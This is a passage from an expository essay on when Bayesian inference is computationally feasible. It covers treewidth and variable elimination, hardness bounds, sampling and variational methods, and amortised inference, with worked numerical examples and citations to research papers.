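Other guarantees have more explicit assumptions. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) gives a polynomial-time posterior sampler for signals in which each entry is either zero or drawn from a bell curve. The sampler needs not many more measurements than there are non-zero entries. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) proves convergence under what it calls mild assumptions about the posterior itself. It also notes that nobody knows which priors and likelihoods produce a posterior that satisfies an assumption used in earlier work. A user can therefore be unable to tell whether a method's guarantee covers her problem.

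### Are the environments that agents meet hard in this way?

If modern cryptography is sound, people have made parts of the actual world as hard as the blinking light. Much of the internet's traffic is encrypted, and no feasible reasoner can infer the contents of the messages from the traffic alone. An agent with opponents should expect more cases like this, since anyone who benefits from being unpredictable can choose her moves with a pseudorandom generator.

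Outside such cases, the evidence is limited. Nobody has proved whether diseases, weather or ordinary conversation contain anything like a one-way function. The success of approximate methods is some evidence that many natural problems are easier than the worst case, but this evidence is biased. Researchers tend to publish on the problems where their methods worked, and an agent may never find out which patterns it couldn't detect. For example, someone who watched the blinking light for a year with the best feasible methods would conclude that it was random.

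Kwisthout describes a way to make progress on particular cases, using a model of how people infer others' goals from their actions. Complexity analysis of the model predicts that when someone is pursuing many goals at once, an observer will generally struggle to infer the most probable combination, unless one combination is highly probable. A psychologist could test this by checking whether people do badly when the computation is hard and well when it is easy.

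## What must a problem be like for inference to be feasible?

Shape is the best-studied property that separates networks where inference is easy from those where it is hard, and a weather model can show why it matters.

### Removing one variable at a time

Suppose every day is either dry or wet, and each day's weather depends directly only on the weather the day before. The probability of a dry day is 0.8 after a dry day and 0.4 after a wet day. The first day is dry with probability 0.5. How likely is day 40 to be dry?

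The obvious method goes through all $2^{40}$ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a dry day. *Variable elimination* gets the same answer from a few dozen small sums. Day 1 appears in only two tables, its own and day 2's, so the reasoner can sum over its two values straight away and then forget about it:

$$P(\text{day 2 dry}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

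The same sum with 0.6 and 0.4 in place of the two 0.5s gives 0.64 for day 3. Repeating the step with each new result gives 0.656 for day 4, and later values approach two thirds. After 39 steps, each using a table of four numbers, she has the exact answer for day 40. The method relies on the school rule that $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. The trillion products share most of their factors, and elimination avoids repeating the same multiplications.

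Evidence made forward sampling impractical, but here it makes the calculation easier. Suppose a diary records that day 3 was wet, and the reasoner wants to know whether day 1 was dry. She fixes day 3 as wet and sums over day 2. The probability of a wet day 3 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 if day 1 was dry, and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 if it was wet. Multiplying each by 0.5 and rescaling gives a posterior of 0.14/0.36, or about 39 per cent, that day 1 was dry. If the diary had thirty entries, she would have thirty fewer variables to sum over, while rejection sampling would discard nearly every simulated case.

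### Treewidth

Suppose each pair of neighbouring pixels in a 20 by 20 black-and-white image has a table of weights, with higher weights for matching colours, and the probability of an image is proportional to the product of its weights. This is an *undirected graphical model*, which has links in place of arrows. There are $2^{400}$ possible images, about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$.

The reasoner starts at the top left pixel, which has two neighbours, one to the right and one below. Summing over it leaves a new table that covers both. The table grows as she works along the row. By the end of the row it covers all 20 pixels of the row below and has $2^{20}$ entries, about a million. It stays that size until she nears the bottom of the image. Each step involves at most 21 pixels, so the whole calculation takes under a billion small operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. For a 100 by 100 pixel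 image, the table would need $2^{100}$ entries, which would make the calculation infeasible.

The amount of computation depends on the order in which the reasoner removes variables. If a disease has 30 possible symptoms and she removes the disease first, she is left with a table over all 30 symptoms, which has about a billion entries. If she removes the symptoms first, no step involves more than two variables.

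*Treewidth* measures how much computation is needed under the best possible order. The best order is the one whose largest step involves the fewest variables, and the treewidth is that number of variables minus one. It is 1 for the chain of days and any other network without loops, and 20 for the 20 by 20 grid. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but simple rules, such as always removing the variable with the fewest links, often find a good one.

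For a Bayesian network, one first links any parents that share a child, because the child's probability table involves all its parents at once, and then drops the arrowheads. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that engineers who build these networks commonly give each variable only a few parents as a rule of thumb.

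Sparse dependence is not enough to make inference fast. No pixel in the grid has more than four neighbours, and Cooper's construction works with at most two parents per node. Linking each variable to three others at random usually makes the treewidth grow in proportion to the number of variables. The links must also be arranged so that the variables can be removed in some order without ever producing a large table.

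### Could some other shape do as well?

Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, asked whether any other property of the graph could guarantee feasible inference. For each treewidth, they considered the easiest graph with that treewidth, combined with the hardest tables for that graph. They proved that even then, with only two values per variable, the time for exact inference grows faster than any fixed power of the treewidth. Among restrictions on the graph alone, then, only low treewidth will do. ("Low" leaves some room. A network of a million variables with a treewidth of 20 is perfectly manageable.)

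Their proof uses graph *minors*. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting some variables or links, or merging linked variables into one. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour had shown that every graph of large enough treewidth has a large grid as a minor. One can imitate each of these operations by choosing the tables in the bigger graph. Setting every weight on a link to 1 has the same effect as deleting the link, and giving zero weight to any state in which two linked variables differ has the same effect as merging them. A fast method for the bigger graph would therefore also work on the grid. Since inference on grids is hard, inference on the bigger graph must be hard too.

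The result needed two assumptions. One is a stronger version of P ≠ NP, in which NP problems stay hard even for a solver given extra information that depends only on the length of the input. The other is the *grid-minor hypothesis*, which says that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid of a given size is at most polynomial in the grid's side. The best bound available to Chandrasekaran and his co-authors was exponential in the fifth power of the side, so a graph of very large treewidth might have contained only a small grid.

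The hypothesis has since been proved, so only the assumption about NP remains. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (Chekuri and Chuzhoy, 2013) proved that a graph of treewidth $k$ contains a grid whose side is at least about $k^{1/98}$. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) greatly improved this bound, showing that a treewidth of about $g^9$, up to logarithmic factors, guarantees a $g \times g$ grid.

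This result might still allow exact methods far faster than variable elimination on some tangled graphs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a numerical lower bound on running time under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that satisfiability with three-variable clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. With the exponent of 9, the bound is roughly 2 to the power $k^{1/18}$ for treewidth $k$. For a treewidth of a million, $k^{1/18}$ is about 2, while variable elimination needs tables with 2 to the power of a million entries. For *planar* graphs, which can be drawn without crossing links, the exponent in the bound is about $\sqrt{k}$, which is a much more serious obstacle.

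Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag use a different proof to get a lower bound closer to the running time of elimination. They start from *constraint satisfaction*, which means giving each variable a value so that no pair breaks a rule, as in timetabling, and encode it as a Bayesian network. As in Cooper's proof, a series of "and" nodes checks that every rule holds. Joining these nodes carelessly could greatly increase the treewidth, so they arrange the nodes along a tree that already fits the original problem, which adds only a small constant to the treewidth.

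An earlier theorem by Dániel Marx then implies that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every network of large treewidth. The exponent in the running time must grow nearly as fast as the treewidth. But the proof uses variables with no limit on their number of values, so it has little bearing on networks of yes-or-no variables, the kind Chandrasekaran and colleagues cover.

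These lower bounds apply to methods that must work for *every* choice of tables on a graph. An agent whose tables are of a convenient kind may do much better.

### Convenient probabilities

Dagum and Luby's fast algorithm for networks without extreme probabilities is one example. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) restates their condition using a *local variance bound*. This is the largest ratio, across the network, between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's parents can give one of its values. For a positive test at the screening clinic, that ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8. For the sampling result, the bound only has to cover the evidence and the variables being queried.

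*Likelihood weighting*, a refinement of forward sampling, shows why this ratio matters. The reasoner fixes the observed variables at their observed values, simulates the others, and weights each simulated case by how probable it makes the evidence. She never discards a case. But if a few cases have much larger weights than the rest, they dominate the average and she needs many more samples. With five tests like the clinic's, the weights can differ by a factor of up to $8^5$, or about 33,000. With thirty, the factor can reach about $10^{27}$. Thirty weak findings, each with a ratio of 1.5, give a factor of up to about 190,000, which is manageable.

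The number of findings therefore matters as well as their strength. Dagum and Luby proved that without a limit on that number, approximation is NP-hard even if every probability in the network is moderate, because many weak findings can together constrain the network as strictly as a logical rule.

Kwisthout collects results like this one using *parameterised complexity*, the study of whether a hard problem becomes easy once certain quantities have a fixed limit. The table gives some of his findings for estimating a posterior by random sampling.

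| Quantities with a fixed limit | Fast and reliable? |
|---|---|
| Permitted error, number of parents, number of findings | No |
| Permitted error, rarity of the evidence | Yes for absolute error, unknown for relative error |
| Local variance bound only | No |
| Permitted error, local variance bound, number of findings | Yes |
| Permitted error, dependence value | Yes |

The *dependence value* in the last row comes from Dagum and Chavez. It multiplies ratios like the clinic's 8 across the whole network, after taking the evidence into account. A hundred variables with a ratio of 1.1 give a value of about 14,000, but with a ratio of 2 they give about $10^{30}$. Kwisthout points out that one normally can't calculate the dependence value in advance, because the calculation requires the posterior probabilities that the reasoner wants to estimate.

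The table doesn't include treewidth. A network with very high treewidth can still allow good estimates if its dependencies are weak enough.

Another convenient condition is that the links are *attractive*, meaning that linked variables tend to take the same value. In 1993 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair studied the Ising model of magnets that point up or down, in the case where linked magnets prefer to match. They found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the normalising sum to within any chosen relative error, for any graph and however strong the links. Attraction helps because all the preferences are compatible. If three magnets in a triangle each prefer to differ from the other two, at least one pair must be disappointed, and large networks of such conflicts can encode hard puzzles. (The obvious sampler, which flips one magnet at a time, can still be extremely slow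 on attractive models, so Jerrum and Sinclair used a different one.)

Their guarantee also requires all outside influences on the magnets to push in the same direction, and evidence often pushes in different directions. In a noisy photograph, some observed pixels are evidence that the true colour is black and others that it is white. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although finding the single most probable image is easy. Evidence can also make variables repel each other. Two diseases that both cause a cough may be unrelated in the general population, but if a doctor rules out one of them in a coughing patient, the other becomes more likely.

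### Easy cases of the opposite kind

*Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (Poole, 1993) presents a method that works best when probabilities are close to zero or one rather than moderate. Probabilities are often this extreme when an engineer diagnoses a system that works most of the time.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and each independently fails with probability 1 in 10,000. The machine has $2^{1000}$ possible states, but the roughly 500,000 states with at most two failed parts hold about 99.98 per cent of the probability. A search that examines the most probable states first can therefore stop early, and the total probability of the states it hasn't examined limits the error. Cooper's networks also contain extreme probabilities, but their coins are fair, so no small group of states holds most of the probability.

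Inference can also be feasible at the opposite extreme from low treewidth, in large networks where many influences average out. *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* gives rigorous bounds for such networks and proves how quickly the bounds tighten as the network grows. For example, suppose a voter is slightly influenced by each of 1,000 acquaintances, who decide by independent coin flips whether to favour a proposal. The share in favour will almost always be between 45 and 55 per cent, so a reasoner can predict the total influence on the voter without tracking each acquaintance.

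A problem can be easy because its variables have few connections or very many weak ones, or because its probabilities are moderate or extreme. None of these conditions is necessary, and a method designed for one of them can fail badly on a problem that is easy for a different reason.

### Looking for a short proof

In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025) present a way to reason with general rules about objects without restricting the graph or the tables. It works in an *open universe*, where the reasoner doesn't know which objects exist and there may be infinitely many.

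One of their examples has a rule that if $x$ and $y$ are rivals in a love triangle, they are at war with probability at least 0.75. The reasoner also knows that everyone else is Antony's rival for Cleopatra. What is the probability that Antony is at war with Octavian? If one writes "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the average value of a statement is its probability, so the rule becomes an inequality between averages:

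$$E[\text{War} \times \text{Triangle}] \ge 0.75 \times E[\text{Triangle}]$$

The love triangle is certain, so the right-hand side is 0.75, and the probability of war must be at least 0.75. In general, the method tests a claim by adding it to the known rules and searching for a contradiction. It tries to combine the inequalities with squared expressions, which can't be negative, to get −1. If it succeeds, the claim must be false.

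Inference is still feasible with infinitely many objects, because those without names are interchangeable and a few can represent them all. The running time depends mainly on the *degree* of the proof, which is the highest total power in its expressions. If the degree and the maximum number of variables in a rule are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of rules and named objects. A degree of 4 is enough to prove Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability.

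But Ge and colleagues admit that they don't know in advance what degree a given problem will need. In the worst case, the required degree grows in proportion to the number of variables, and the running time becomes exponential. They compare their method with practical programs for Boolean satisfiability, which accept any formula but finish in a reasonable time only on some. Stopping at a low degree still gives a valid bound, but it may be too loose to be useful.

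Their method, though unusually general, also can't represent independence between two variables, which is one of the most valuable kinds of structure. Variable elimination depends entirely on such independence. The reasoner could forget about day 1 only because day 3 depends on it solely through day 2.

### Restricted inputs or inexact answers?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that approximation can't cure intractability and that modellers should restrict the inputs instead. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which becomes tractable when the network has low treewidth. Modellers who make that restriction can compute the explanation exactly instead of approximating it.

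This is largely true for explanations. Kwisthout later proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, low treewidth is necessary even for an algorithm that only approximates the best explanation in probability, content or rank, except perhaps on networks with special structure. Only an algorithm that need only be probably right can sometimes work without low treewidth.

Computing probabilities is different, because the reasoner sometimes has to both restrict the inputs and give up exactness. Dagum and Chavez proved that exact inference remains #P-hard however close the dependence value is to 1, its lowest possible value, yet a randomised approximation is fast when the value is small. Similarly, for Jerrum and Sinclair's attractive magnets, computing the normalising sum exactly is #P-hard but estimating it is not. The letter is right that approximation by itself can't make Bayesian inference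 tractable, but an agent that insisted on exact answers would fail on many problems it could handle approximately.

### Whose knowledge is the graph?

There is good evidence here that feasible methods succeed only by exploiting structure (premise 2 of the argument against inferring orthogonality from the Bayesian ideal). The evidence that this structure is domain-specific (premise 3) is mixed.

Problems in many different subjects can have low treewidth, weak dependence, attraction or rare failures. Chains occur in weather, speech and the order of genes along a chromosome, and rare failures occur in aircraft as well as power stations. Variable elimination runs the same way on all the chains. Before starting inference, a program could check several of these conditions by trying a few elimination orders or reading the ratios off the tables, and then choose a suitable method without any information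 about whether the variables stand for genes or days.

The elimination algorithm is general, but its speed in a particular case depends mostly on the graph it is given. Someone has to supply that graph from knowledge of the domain. For example, tomorrow's weather depends on today's and not directly on last Tuesday's, but knowing this doesn't help someone repair a radio.

An agent can sometimes learn the graph from data with an equally general method. Suppose it has many records of 40-day periods, but the columns have been shuffled so it doesn't know which day is which. C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed in 1968 how to find the best-fitting tree. The agent measures how strongly the two columns in each of the 780 pairs depend on each other, then adds links from the strongest down, skipping any that would close a loop. With enough records, it recovers the chain of days without knowing anything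 about weather. More complex graphs are harder to learn. Nathan Srebro proved in 2001 that finding the best-fitting network within a given treewidth limit is NP-hard for any limit of 2 or more.

Even exact calculation can give bad answers if the graph is wrong. In the weather chain, each extra day multiplies the influence of the first day by 0.4, so by day 40 almost none remains. In a region with long droughts, a dry first day is evidence that day 40 will be dry, and a reasoner who uses the chain will miss that evidence. Adding one variable for "drought year", linked to every day, would fix this with little extra computation, since it raises the treewidth only from 1 to 2. But the reasoner has to know, or find out, that the region has droughts.

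## What do sampling and variational methods assume about a problem?

Many useful models combine high treewidth, strong dependencies and plenty of evidence, so none of the fast methods above covers them. For these models, statisticians usually use one of two general techniques. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* walks randomly among the hypotheses, spending more time at the more probable ones. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Both techniques apply to almost any model, but the user has to choose several settings, and good choices depend on what the posterior looks like.

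### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Suppose a hiker's phone measures her distance from each of two radio masts. Each distance puts her somewhere on a circle, and the circles cross at two points, one on each side of the line through the masts. The measurements are slightly noisy, so the posterior over her position has a peak around each point.

The *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* samples from a posterior $p$ like this:

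1. Start at any position $x$.
2. Propose a new position $x'$, drawn at random from a *proposal distribution* $q(x' \mid x)$. For example, go about a metre in a random direction.
3. Calculate the acceptance probability

$$a = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. Move to $x'$ with probability $a$, and otherwise stay at $x$. Record the position and go back to step 2.

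If the proposal is equally likely in both directions, the two $q$ terms cancel. The walk then accepts every move to a more probable position, and accepts a move to a position a third as probable with probability 1/3. As *Score-based Metropolis-Hastings for Fractional Langevin Algorithms* (2026) notes, the formula needs $p$ only up to a normalising constant. The normalising sum, which accounted for most of the difficulty of exact inference, appears in both $p(x')$ and $p(x)$ and cancels.

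The formula also ensures *detailed balance*, which means that in the long run the walk goes from $x$ to $x'$ as often as from $x'$ to $x$. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) describes the rule as a way to turn any proposal the user chooses into a walk with this property. If the proposals can eventually reach every position, the share of time the walk spends at each position approaches its posterior probability.

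*Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2021) explains that statisticians call such methods "exact" for this reason. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws. The paper adds that the error can still be considerable after very many draws. Any finite run is therefore approximate inference by the definition used here.

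### How long the walk takes

The *mixing time* is the number of steps the walk needs, from any starting point, before the distribution of its position is close to the posterior. In the hiker example, it depends on how often the walk crosses between the two peaks.

Suppose the ground between the peaks is so improbable that a walk with one-metre proposals has a chance of about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, of crossing it at each step. The walk then needs roughly half a billion steps to cross once, and many crossings to estimate how probable each side is. Until the first crossing, its samples all cluster around one peak, with no sign that there is another.

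Someone who knows how the phone works can do much better by adding a second kind of proposal, which reflects the current position across the line through the masts. The reflected point is exactly as far from each mast, so it fits the measurements equally well and only its prior probability can differ. If the map makes the north side four times as probable as the south, the rule accepts every reflection to the north and a quarter of those to the south. The walk then crosses within a few steps and spends four fifths of its time in the north, which is the correct share. This proposal relies on the geometry of the masts, so it would be useless for estimating the size of a tumour.

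She could also propose positions at random from the whole map, without knowing anything about the masts. If the map is 10 kilometres square and each peak covers about 100 square metres, one proposal in a million lands on the other peak. This works better than the one-metre walk, but it is feasible only because there are two unknowns. With twenty unknowns, each confined to a thousandth of its range, the chance of a proposal landing on the other peak would be $10^{-60}$.

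Some methods learn about a posterior only by looking up its height and slope at chosen points. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (2025) shows that, for smooth posteriors in general, every such method needs a number of look-ups that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) proves that if the number of variables is fixed, the number of look-ups can be polynomial in everything else, even when the posterior has many peaks.

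A posterior is much easier to sample from if it has one peak and falls away at a similar rate in every direction. *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2026) reports that the number of look-ups needed for such a posterior grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of variables. A walk with small steps works well on posteriors roughly like this. The exponential bound does not apply to the reflection, because the reflection relies on a fact about the masts that would take many look-ups to discover.

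### Turning over many magnets at once

The Ising model of attractive magnets has a similar pair of peaks. When the attraction is strong, nearly all the magnets point up or nearly all point down. A sampler that flips one magnet at a time is slow to move between these two arrangements because the states in between are improbable. Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang proposed a better move in the late 1980s.

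Suppose each matching pair of linked magnets multiplies a state's weight by 10. The Swendsen-Wang move keeps each link between matching magnets with probability $1 - 1/10$, or 0.9, and cuts every other link. The remaining links join the magnets into clusters. A fair coin toss for each cluster then sets all its magnets to point up or down together, so a single toss can flip almost the whole system. The move needs no acceptance test, because the probability of keeping a link ensures detailed balance.

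Heng Guo and Mark Jerrum proved that this walk mixes in polynomial time on any graph and at any temperature, as Blanca, Chen and Vigoda (2018) report in *Swendsen-Wang Dynamics for General Graphs in the Tree Uniqueness Region*. But *Rapid Mixing Swendsen-Wang Sampler for Stochastic Partitioned Attractive Models* (2017) notes that for some graphs with $n$ magnets the bound is of order $n^{10}$, which is $10^{20}$ steps for 100 magnets, though researchers conjecture that the real time is much shorter. Sharper results exist for particular graphs. When every magnet is linked to every other, Long, Nachmias and colleagues (2011) showed in *A power law of order 1/4 for critical mean-field Swendsen-Wang dynamics* that the mixing time grows only as $n^{1/4}$, even at the temperature where mixing is slowest.

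A small change to the model can make the cluster move ineffective. In the *Potts model*, each site has one of several colours instead of pointing up or down, and linked sites are again more likely to match. Gheissari, Lubetzky and Peres (2017) proved in *Exponentially slow mixing in the mean-field Swendsen-Wang dynamics* that, with three or more colours and every site linked to every other, the mixing time is exponential in the number of sites over a range of temperatures. In that range, states with one dominant colour and states with all colours mixed can both be probable, and the cluster move hardly ever turns one kind into the other.

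*Rapid Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for Monotone Systems via Entropic Independence* (2025) proves that a closely related walk mixes in nearly linear time, but only under Jerrum and Sinclair's condition that all outside influences act in the same direction.

The Swendsen-Wang move exploits the attraction between spins and the symmetry between up and down. Black and white pixels can have the same attraction and symmetry, so the move isn't specific to physics, but someone still has to recognise that a problem has this structure.

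### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference turns updating into a search for the best fit. The user chooses a family of manageable distributions, such as bell curves, and a program looks for the member $q$ with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the posterior $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unknown normalising sum adds the same constant for every $q$, so the program can ignore it.

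Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different measure, the *reverse* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. Suppose the hiker is equally likely to be at either point, and the family contains only single bell curves. A narrow curve that fits one peak is about twice as high as the posterior there, so $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about $\log 2$, or 0.69. A wide curve that covers both peaks must put some probability on the ground between them. If a tenth of its probability falls where the posterior is $e^{20}$ times lower than the curve, that tenth alone adds 2 to the divergence. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ therefore produces a curve that fits one peak and leaves out the other.

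The *forward* direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over the posterior. The narrow curve scores very badly because half the posterior lies where the curve is almost zero. The wide curve scores better, although its highest point is midway between the peaks, where the hiker almost certainly isn't. Most software uses the reverse direction because averaging over a simple $q$ is easy and averaging over an unknown $p$ is hard.

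### How 1 becomes 0.19

A common family, called the *mean-field* or *fully factorised* approximation, treats all the variables as independent. To see its effect, suppose a surveyor measures the heights of two hills from the same base camp. Most of her uncertainty is about the camp's altitude, so if one estimate is too low, the other probably is too. Her posterior is a two-dimensional bell curve in which each height has a variance of 1 square metre and the correlation between them is 0.9.

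The best factorised bell curve has exactly the right averages. If it gives each height a variance of $s$, the part of $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ that depends on $s$ is, for each height,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{1 - 0.9^2} - \log s\right)$$

This is smallest when $s = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. That is the variance she would have left for one hill if she knew the exact height of the other, which she doesn't. The exact posterior gives a 2.3 per cent chance that a given hill is more than 2 metres higher than her estimate, while the approximation makes it about one in 450,000. (Minimising the forward divergence would give the correct variance of 1 for each hill, but would still lose the correlation.)

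This error does no harm if she wants only a best estimate of each height. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, with enough data, mean-field estimates lose essentially no accuracy in a broad class of models, even though they understate the uncertainty. The error is also negligible when the dependence is weak. With a correlation of 0.1, the approximate variance would be 0.99. For large regression problems, *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) gives a condition on the total strength of the interactions under which mean-field variances are expected to be correct.

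If she knows which variables depend strongly on each other, she can group them into blocks and treat only the blocks as independent. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) describes such a block approximation, which preserves the dependence within each block. Here she would put the two hills in one block because they share a base camp.

Mean-field methods are often called overconfident, but they can understate or overstate uncertainty depending on the question. The exact variance of the two heights' sum is 3.8, and the variance of their difference is 0.2 because the camp's altitude cancels out. The factorised approximation gives 0.38 for both, so it understates the variance of the sum tenfold and nearly doubles that of the difference. The ratios of approximate to exact variance are 0.1 and 1.9, which average 1. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference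 can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that these ratios average 1 along the main axes of any bell-shaped posterior.

In Bayesian linear regression with a standard prior, the approximation is also provably too uncertain, on average, about new cases that resemble the training data. In an extreme example with 1,024 inputs that always rise and fall together, its predictions for such cases were almost as uncertain as they would have been without any data. Shrinking the variances fixed this, but widening them was often the best correction for unfamiliar cases. The right adjustment therefore depends on which cases the user expects to predict.

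### What the user has to supply

| Method | General rule | Supplied for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Accept or reject each proposed move by the Metropolis-Hastings formula | Proposal, parameterisation, starting point, stopping time |
| Variational inference | Minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence within the family | Family, direction of the divergence, parameterisation, starting point, optimiser, stopping time |

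The *parameterisation* is the choice of which quantities to treat as unknowns. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how well a treatment works in each of 20 hospitals, and also how much hospitals differ. If they hardly differ, all 20 effects lie close to the average, but if they differ a lot, the effects can be spread widely. This gives the posterior the shape of a funnel. In a standard test case devised by Radford Neal, the funnel's mouth is about 400 times as wide as its neck, so a sampler's step that suits the mouth is much too long for the neck.

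The researcher can often remove the funnel by describing each hospital by how many standard deviations it is from the average. This works well when each hospital has little data, but the original description is often better when there is plenty.

It is hard to know when to stop because neither rule shows when the answer is good enough. Users often run several walks from different starting points and check whether they agree, but walks that all start near one peak will agree even if they all miss another. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) also note in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* that neither method guarantees accuracy in the regions that matter most for a decision. For this reason, some researchers choose approximations based on the decisions they lead to.

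### Can software find these settings itself?

Modern software chooses many of the settings automatically. If it can do this well for any posterior, the user doesn't need to supply domain knowledge, and the premise that feasible methods rely on domain-specific structure looks weaker.

The No-U-Turn Sampler is one of the most widely used automatic methods. It treats the current position as a ball, gives it a random push and simulates its path across a landscape in which probable regions are low ground. It ends the path when the ball starts to turn back, so the user doesn't have to choose a path length. But Bou-Rabee, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Within-Orbit Adaptive Leapfrog No-U-Turn Sampler* that the sampler keeps the same step size throughout the simulation, which causes trouble in a funnel. Their version adjusts the step size along the path and does much better there.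 It still has three settings, including a limit on the simulation error, and Bou-Rabee and colleagues say that the theory for tuning such settings is underdeveloped.

The standard sampler also adjusts its scale for each variable during a warm-up period. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) tested this on a funnel, where one variable controls the scale of 20 others, and found the results unreliable, probably because the sampler never travelled the funnel's full length. The paper's method was much more efficient, but it uses the model's explicit hierarchy.

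These methods adapt to the shape of the regions they visit, so they can't adapt to a peak they have never been near. *Parallel tempering* solves this problem for the hiker without using any knowledge of masts. It runs extra walks on flattened versions of the posterior and lets the walks swap positions. If one version raises every probability to the power of 1/10, her chance of crossing rises from $e^{-20}$ to roughly $e^{-2}$, or 14 per cent.

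Tempering is therefore good evidence that a general method can sometimes replace a specially designed proposal. But it also relies on look-ups, so the exponential lower bound applies to it. In tests with two peaks, *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) found that tempering recovered the peaks' relative sizes accurately at first, but became less accurate as the peaks moved apart and the number of variables grew.

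Another approach is to train a neural network to sample from one particular posterior. He, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *No Trick, No Treat* that networks trained without simulating whole sampling paths tended to collapse onto a few peaks. They also found that nearly all successful neural samplers had the posterior's slope built into them. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) reports that trained samplers gave two peaks the wrong shares of probability, and that combining them with tempering and a Metropolis correction restored the right ones. (Networks that learn from many inference problems to answer new ones are a separate case.)

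A missing peak may be detectable without knowing the true answer. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) does this by searching for peaks directly, and on its test problems tempering needed about 16 times as much computation to get the same information. But the search can also miss peaks, so finding no new ones doesn't prove that none are missing.

*The Curious Case of the Default Settings* (Andersen, Bersson and Broderick, 2026) tested the default settings of three popular packages for variational inference. The main test had one unknown and a bell-shaped posterior that the approximating family could match exactly. One package, PyMC, still reported a standard deviation about 5 per cent too large after millions of iterations. Using more random samples per iteration or a different optimiser fixed this. Another package, TensorFlow Probability, returned nonsense without an error message when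 the unknown had to lie between 0 and 1 and the user had not specified a suitable transformation. When the posterior had two peaks, the starting point determined which one the program found.

A much larger evaluation, *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference* (Campbell, Huggins and colleagues, 2026), tested 56 optimisers on 1,092 inference problems. These optimisers are supposed to need little or no tuning. None was clearly the best, and the one that was perhaps strongest came first on only about 7 per cent of the problems. Most of the optimisers failed on more than a fifth of the problems of at least one type. But running five of them side by side and keeping the best result rarely failed, and it came close to the best performance of all 56.

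This combination of five is some of the strongest evidence in favour of automatic methods, because it requires no information about whether a model describes hospitals or hills. It adapts to the numerical difficulty of the fit, which can be similar in unrelated subjects. But Campbell and colleagues chose the default step sizes by how well they performed on a collection of existing statistical models, so the defaults reflect the kinds of problems statisticians tend to have. The evaluation also measured only how well each optimiser minimised its objective, not whether the family was suitable. If the family contains only single bell curves, even a perfect optimiser will place the hiker confidently on one side of the masts.

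## When a system learns to infer from examples, what does it learn?

Sampling and variational methods start from scratch on every problem. If the hiker walks on for a kilometre and her phone measures two new distances, the program must start a new random walk, even though the new problem is almost the same as the old one. *Amortised inference* avoids this repetition by training one function, usually a neural network, on a large collection of inference problems. The trained function then answers each new problem almost instantly. The term comes from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later answers.

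### Learning a posterior that nobody computed

The designer can train the network without knowing any correct posteriors. For the screening clinic, she writes a program that simulates patients, using the 1 per cent prior and the test's error rates, and records which of them have cancer. The network receives each patient's test result and outputs a probability of cancer. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of $-\log v$, where $v$ is the probability the network gave to the patient's true condition.

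Of every 107 simulated patients who test positive, 8 have cancer. If the network outputs $q$ for all of them, its average penalty is

$$-\frac{8}{107}\log q - \frac{99}{107}\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 8/107, or 7.5 per cent. The network ends up with the exact posterior without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

For any hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$, the training objective is

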